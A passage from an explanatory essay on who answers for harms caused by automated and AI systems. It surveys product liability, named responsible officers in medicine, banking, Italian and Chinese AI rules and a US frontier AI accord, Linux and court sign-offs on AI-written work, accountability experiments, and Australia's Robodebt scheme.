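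If a car like Uber's killed a pedestrian under these rules, the family could claim compensation from its manufacturer by showing that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A driver's inattention would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the family, although the pedestrian's own carelessness might. In judging whether the car was defective, the court would also consider how the car could keep learning after its release.

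The rules also help victims who cannot see how the system works. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company does not. When a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely.

These rules still leave gaps. A diagnostic program that misses 2 per cent of tumours may be as safe as anyone can expect, in which case it isn't defective and patients whose tumours it missed get no compensation. In many EU countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A woman who lost her disability allowance because of a faulty model would usually have to seek compensation under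 other laws.

Victims can also be compensated without learning what happened. Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement, but the fullest public explanation of her death came from the NTSB. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of damages suits. An investigator working under those rules can sometimes give victims a better account than a named employee who fears prosecution.

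### What a name can create

Naming works best for obligations that people can ordinarily take on by agreement. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank if the friend stops paying, even though the guarantor did nothing wrong. A company can agree to pay for all the harm its software causes. An individual engineer could too, but few could afford to pay, so naming one is a poor substitute for insurance.

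A person can also agree to watch for failures and, if they happen, explain them to the people affected. If she then neglects to watch, she may deserve blame that she otherwise would not. But this works only if she accepted the role freely and can carry it out. An employee who finds her name on a form, or who would lose her job by refusing, has not given the consent that Champagne and Tonkens require.

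Naming a person in advance cannot make her blameworthy if she is careful, and it cannot give her knowledge, time or a working off switch. The organisation has to supply those separately. If it doesn't, she can honestly promise victims little more than an explanation of why she couldn't help.

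## Who is named in practice, and does it change how people check?

Medicine manufacturers, banks, courts and software projects already hold someone responsible for work that nobody can check in full. Some of these arrangements give the named person the power to stop a bad result. Others require only a signature, and some don't name anyone.

| Arrangement | Who is named | What they must know | What they can stop | After a failure |
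|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine batches (EU) | A "qualified person" at the manufacturer | How companies make and test medicines | Any batch, before sale | Possible suspension from the role |
| Finance (UK) | Senior managers, each with written duties | Enough to take reasonable steps | Activities in their area | Fine or ban if they didn't take those steps |
| Public decisions (Italy) | The official who decides | No fixed standard, but the authority must train staff | The decision in front of them | Ordinary rules on officials' liability |
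| Algorithm filing (China) | Apparently a person responsible for algorithm security | No clear standard | Unclear | Mainly penalties for the company |
| White House accord (US) | No individual | – | – | No announced penalty |
| Linux kernel | The person who submits the code | Where the code came from and what it does | Their own submission | Rejection or a ban |
| Federal court filings (US) | The lawyer who signs | That the legal claims hold up, after reasonable inquiry | The filing | Fines, removal from the case, professional discipline |

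### The person who releases a batch of medicine

The EU's main law on medicines, Directive 2001/83/EC, requires every manufacturer to have at least one qualified person permanently available. This person normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject, and two years' practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the qualified person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the product's licence.

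She does not repeat the work. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, so a laboratory tests a sample. EU guidance lets her rely on records from colleagues and contractors, as long as she has good reason to think their quality systems work. She can therefore vouch for a million tablets without examining any herself.

The arrangement is strong because the batch stays in the warehouse until the responsible qualified person acts, even if she is ill and no other qualified person can cover for her.

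However, her certificate is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. In 2018 regulators began recalling blood pressure drugs that contained valsartan, because some of it was contaminated with NDMA, which probably causes cancer. A Chinese supplier had changed its manufacturing process several years earlier. Batches kept passing because the standard tests did not include one for NDMA. A more conscientious signatory with the same test results would have released them too.

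Batch certification also depends on a stable process, which is a problem for some kinds of AI. Draft EU guidance from July 2025 on AI in medicine manufacturing would keep models that continue to learn, and generative models, out of critical uses. It would allow frozen models that always give the same output for the same input. A qualified person could rely on test results for such a model much as she relies on them for a tablet press.

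### Senior managers in British finance

A qualified person answers for each batch, whereas a senior manager in a British bank answers for a whole area of the business. The senior managers regime began in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped responsibility for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities.

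If a firm breaks the rules, regulators can act against the manager in charge of the area concerned, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that idea before the regime started. A careful manager therefore has a defence, unlike the general in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal.

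The case most relevant to automated systems is that of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, many customers could not use their accounts properly, and normal service did not fully return until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly, including when he relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

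Abarca's duty was to get good evidence that the platform would work and to question the supplier's assurances, but nobody expected him to understand the code. This is a realistic standard for an executive whose firm buys a learned model, and it is close to the duty of inquiry that Huq would apply to officials.

It is harder to say whether the regime has made managers check more. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that it had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. Regulators have rarely fined senior managers. The first to be fined, in 2018, was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who paid about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Fines may be rare because managers became more careful, or because regulators struggle to prove these cases. Britain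 has no comparable group of banks outside the regime that would help to settle this.

The regime has no separate post for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2024 that a firm's chief operations officer would usually be responsible for its technology, and its chief risk officer for overall risk controls. This avoids creating an AI officer who would be blamed for a system that other executives chose. But two executives might each assume the other has tested a model that approves loans.

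### The regulators' debate about the human in the loop

Alexander (May 2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that some financial regulators doubt whether to rely on a human in the loop. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

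Other regulators have put more emphasis on checking individual decisions. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. Both positions can make sense at different stages. Early on, a bank has little evidence about how its chatbot fails, so someone reading the answers may prevent harm and learn about those failures. After a few million conversations, someone who approves answers all day will probably miss many of the remaining errors, and the bank would learn more from samples and planted mistakes.

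The best argument for putting overall accountability first is that only somebody senior can order those tests, pay for them and withdraw the system if it fails them. But an executive who answers for everything the bank's software does may know little about any of it. The bank also needs somebody who can unfreeze a customer's wrongly frozen account the same day.

### Italy's responsible official

Italy's Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Orrick's *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025). Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support their work. In Galetta and D'Ancona's translation, a person keeps the power to decide and "remains solely responsible" for the result. Similar provisions leave medical decisions to doctors and require judges to interpret the law and assess the evidence themselves.

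The law did not need to create a new post, because Italian authorities have had to assign each administrative procedure to a particular official, and tell the people involved who it is, since 1990. A citizen who receives a refusal should therefore already know that official's name.

Article 14 is much less clear about what the official must know. It requires authorities to train their staff and take technical and organisational measures so that they use AI responsibly, but it sets no test of whether an official understands a particular system. The Italian courts had already required that a person be able to overrule the software, but an official can do so only if she has evidence besides the software's answer. Article 14 also lists shorter procedures among the purposes of using AI, so an authority that judges its success by the time it saves may not give her long enough to look for that evidence.

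The word "solely" is also troubling. Its most sensible purpose is to stop officials from blaming the software, but taken literally it could make a clerk answer for a faulty model that her ministry bought and a supplier trained. That would put her in a moral crumple zone. A court could avoid this by holding her responsible for the decision and the ministry for choosing the system.

Italian law doesn't always rely on an official's judgement. Galetta and D'Ancona report that traffic authorities can detect offences such as speeding automatically, but Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases accepts this only if the device has technical approval. This is sensible for speed cameras, because an official cannot tell from a photograph whether a car was doing 62 or 68 kilometres per hour, so their signature would add nothing to a test of the camera.

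### Does China require a named security officer?

China requires companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator. The 2022 rule that created the registry, quoted in Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, requires the provider's name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and similar information, but not the name of an individual.

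The forms appear to go further than the rule. Companies must give information about "responsible personnel", according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from Sabio, a firm that helps foreign companies with the process. BestHub's *Understanding China's Algorithm Filing Requirements* lists a commitment by the person responsible for algorithm security among the filing documents. A government guide, the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists a commitment letter and a form on how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, but doesn't mention a named officer. So a company should probably expect to name someone, although the clearest evidence comes from commercial guides.

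The officer is a small part of what the company must report, and the public sees only some of it. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a law firm's guide, says that the form must describe a dedicated security department and its policies for monitoring, emergencies, ethical review and penalties for violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined the registry's user manual and found that companies must also list the data sets they used to train a model and state where each came from.

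None of these sources describes an officer who must personally approve each model or who can stop a release; the regulator has that power. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that ordinary registration was largely a formality, while the authorities put public-facing generative models through several rounds of testing. A company whose model did poorly had to adjust it and retake the tests. Testing gives the authorities evidence that a signature can't, but the people interviewed agreed that the tests were mainly about the content of the model's answers, so a model could satisfy the censors and still give dangerous medical advice.

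BestHub puts the fines at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. For a large company, the threat of removal from app stores matters much more.

### The White House timetable

The American government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company promised four layers of control:

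- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the teams and receives the reports.

The companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards. The commitment on the board committee is less firm, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying each company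 "will aim" for a meeting by that January date.

These published terms don't require a company to name a responsible individual. The chief executives and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman signed the September document, so the public knows who made the promises. But signing for a company does not make someone personally answerable for a particular model, and the terms don't specify who must stop a release if the auditor finds a fault.

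The agreement also has no penalty for breaking the promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it narrow access and still meet the first deadline.

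The accord separates the people who run the controls from those who test them and those who receive the results. A single safety officer would struggle to do all three jobs independently. If the companies also published the auditors' findings and named the person who has to respond to each one, outsiders could tell whether the arrangement was working.

### Signing for code that a machine wrote

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones, has used a personal sign-off since 2004. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify that they have the right to submit the code under an open-source licence. The project introduced the line after the company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put protected code into Linux.

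The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify a contribution. The human submitter must review all the AI-written code, make sure it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line records which tool they used.

The original promise covered where the code came from, and this extends it to whether somebody has properly read the code. The promise about origin has become harder to keep, because a programmer can test whether an AI's code works but usually can't tell whether the model has reproduced a passage from somebody else's program. Reading the code properly is feasible for a ten-line fix, but much less so for someone who asks an agent for 5,000 lines and wants to submit them that afternoon. The agent saves the submitter time, but a volunteer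 who maintains that part of the kernel still has to read the result.

Maintainers are the more important safeguard, because they can refuse a change. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the kernel faulty changes under false names, one of them "James Bond", to see whether reviewers would notice. The sign-offs were worthless because the people named did not exist. The project's technical advisory board later concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every invalid change. When the experiment became known in 2021, a leading maintainer banned contributions from the whole university, since a volunteer project can punish people only by refusing to work with them.

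### Signing for cases that do not exist

Lawyers face much stronger penalties. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Language models often invent cases that sound real, and lawyers have been signing filings that cite these cases.

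The first famous example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), shows that the person who signs a filing may not be the person who did the work. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had falsely named as authors of the invented opinions.

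Courts have since become harsher:

- In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One had added the invented citations, and the others had let the filings go out under their names without checking them. The judge thought that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring lawyers.
- In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were made up.
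- A federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay about $110,000 in penalties and costs.
- England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who mislead a court this way could face proceedings for contempt or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings from around the world in which a court dealt with material fabricated by AI. It contained more than 1,200 rulings by April 2026, up from about 700 at the end of 2025, and several new cases were arriving each day. Many involve people who represented themselves, and the database can include only fabrications that somebody noticed.

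These cases are strong evidence that having to answer for a result by name doesn't ensure that a person checks it carefully. The lawyers knew the rule, they had signed the documents, the penalties were public, and anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two. Overseers of a credit model have a much harder job and usually face less personal risk. But the rising number of cases doesn't prove that signatures are useless, because lawyers' use of AI also rose, and nobody has counted the invented citations that lawyers removed before signing.

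A court could depend less on lawyers' care by having software look up every citation when a filing arrives. This would catch cases that don't exist, but a lawyer would still need to read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

### Experiments on accountability

In "Accountability and Automation Bias" (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They gave students a flight simulation with an imperfect computer aid. They held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, others for how fast they responded or how well they tracked a target, and some for nothing in particular.

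Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things did not have the same effect. If a hospital tells a radiologist that she is responsible for the AI's mistakes but evaluates her only on how many scans she reads per hour, the hourly count is likely to affect how she works more than the stated responsibility does.

Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation bias*, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put them through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but an airline cannot create that feeling by naming someone on a form. The researchers also noticed this pattern only when they looked back through the results, and these pilots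 may simply have been more careful people.

Telling people that they are responsible may also increase checking less than telling them how the system fails. In a more recent experiment with a hiring dashboard, people who had learned about errors in the system checked more, but telling people they were responsible did not increase checking, which surprised the researchers.

There are still few experiments of this kind. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, points out that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, so its findings may not carry over to automation. That older research still helps to explain the mixed results. In their review "Accounting for the Effects of Accountability" (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only if people learn before they decide that they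 will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reach the decision rather than in a particular outcome.

Many workplaces fail these conditions. A benefits officer who knows that her manager wants fewer overrides can satisfy him by agreeing with the software. If people question her only after a disaster, she has reason to prepare a defence, such as a record that she followed the recommended procedure. She would have more reason to think carefully about each case if a colleague picked a few of her cases each week, without knowing the correct decisions, and asked what evidence she had looked at.

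Greater accountability could also make people too suspicious of a good system. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla designed an experiment around this possibility in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They reason that people who expect more scrutiny examine advice more critically, so a small error rate may count more against an algorithm than against a human adviser. The jury studies described earlier suggest that accountability could instead make doctors reluctant to reject an AI's warning, since people may blame a doctor more for rejecting a correct one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom the checker expects to answer to.

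### Robodebt: removing the checks first

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, shows what can happen when a government removes human checks and later looks for the people responsible. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records, and demanded money back when the two did not seem to match.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The program therefore divided the year's income by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits for the second half:

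- **Actual income in each fortnight on benefits:** A$0
- **Income the program assumed:** (13 × A$2,000) ÷ 26 = A$1,000

The program would conclude that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and calculate a debt, although she owed nothing.

Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch usually looked into it and could ask the employer for payslips. They started about 20,000 such reviews a year. The new system removed most of this work and sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. People who disagreed had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from years earlier. If they did not, the program used the average.

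Robodebt counts against the view that a system is safe if somebody can reproduce what it does. Anyone could have done its calculation by hand, but an official who reran the woman's case would have got the same wrong debt. The earlier staff were useful because they looked for evidence that the program did not have. Lawyers in the social services department had also warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

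The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. It repaid the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

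Finding the people responsible took longer. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and in a sealed chapter it referred some people to other bodies. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times in total. Two of them had run the department responsible, but both had left the public service, so the commissioner could not punish them. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025.

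Naming a responsible person in 2015 would probably not have been enough. Everybody already knew who the department's secretary and minister were. An official with the independence of a qualified person might have done more, if the department could not send any letters until she had certified that the method was lawful and that a sample of the debts matched people's payslips. She would have needed protection from a government that was counting on the savings.
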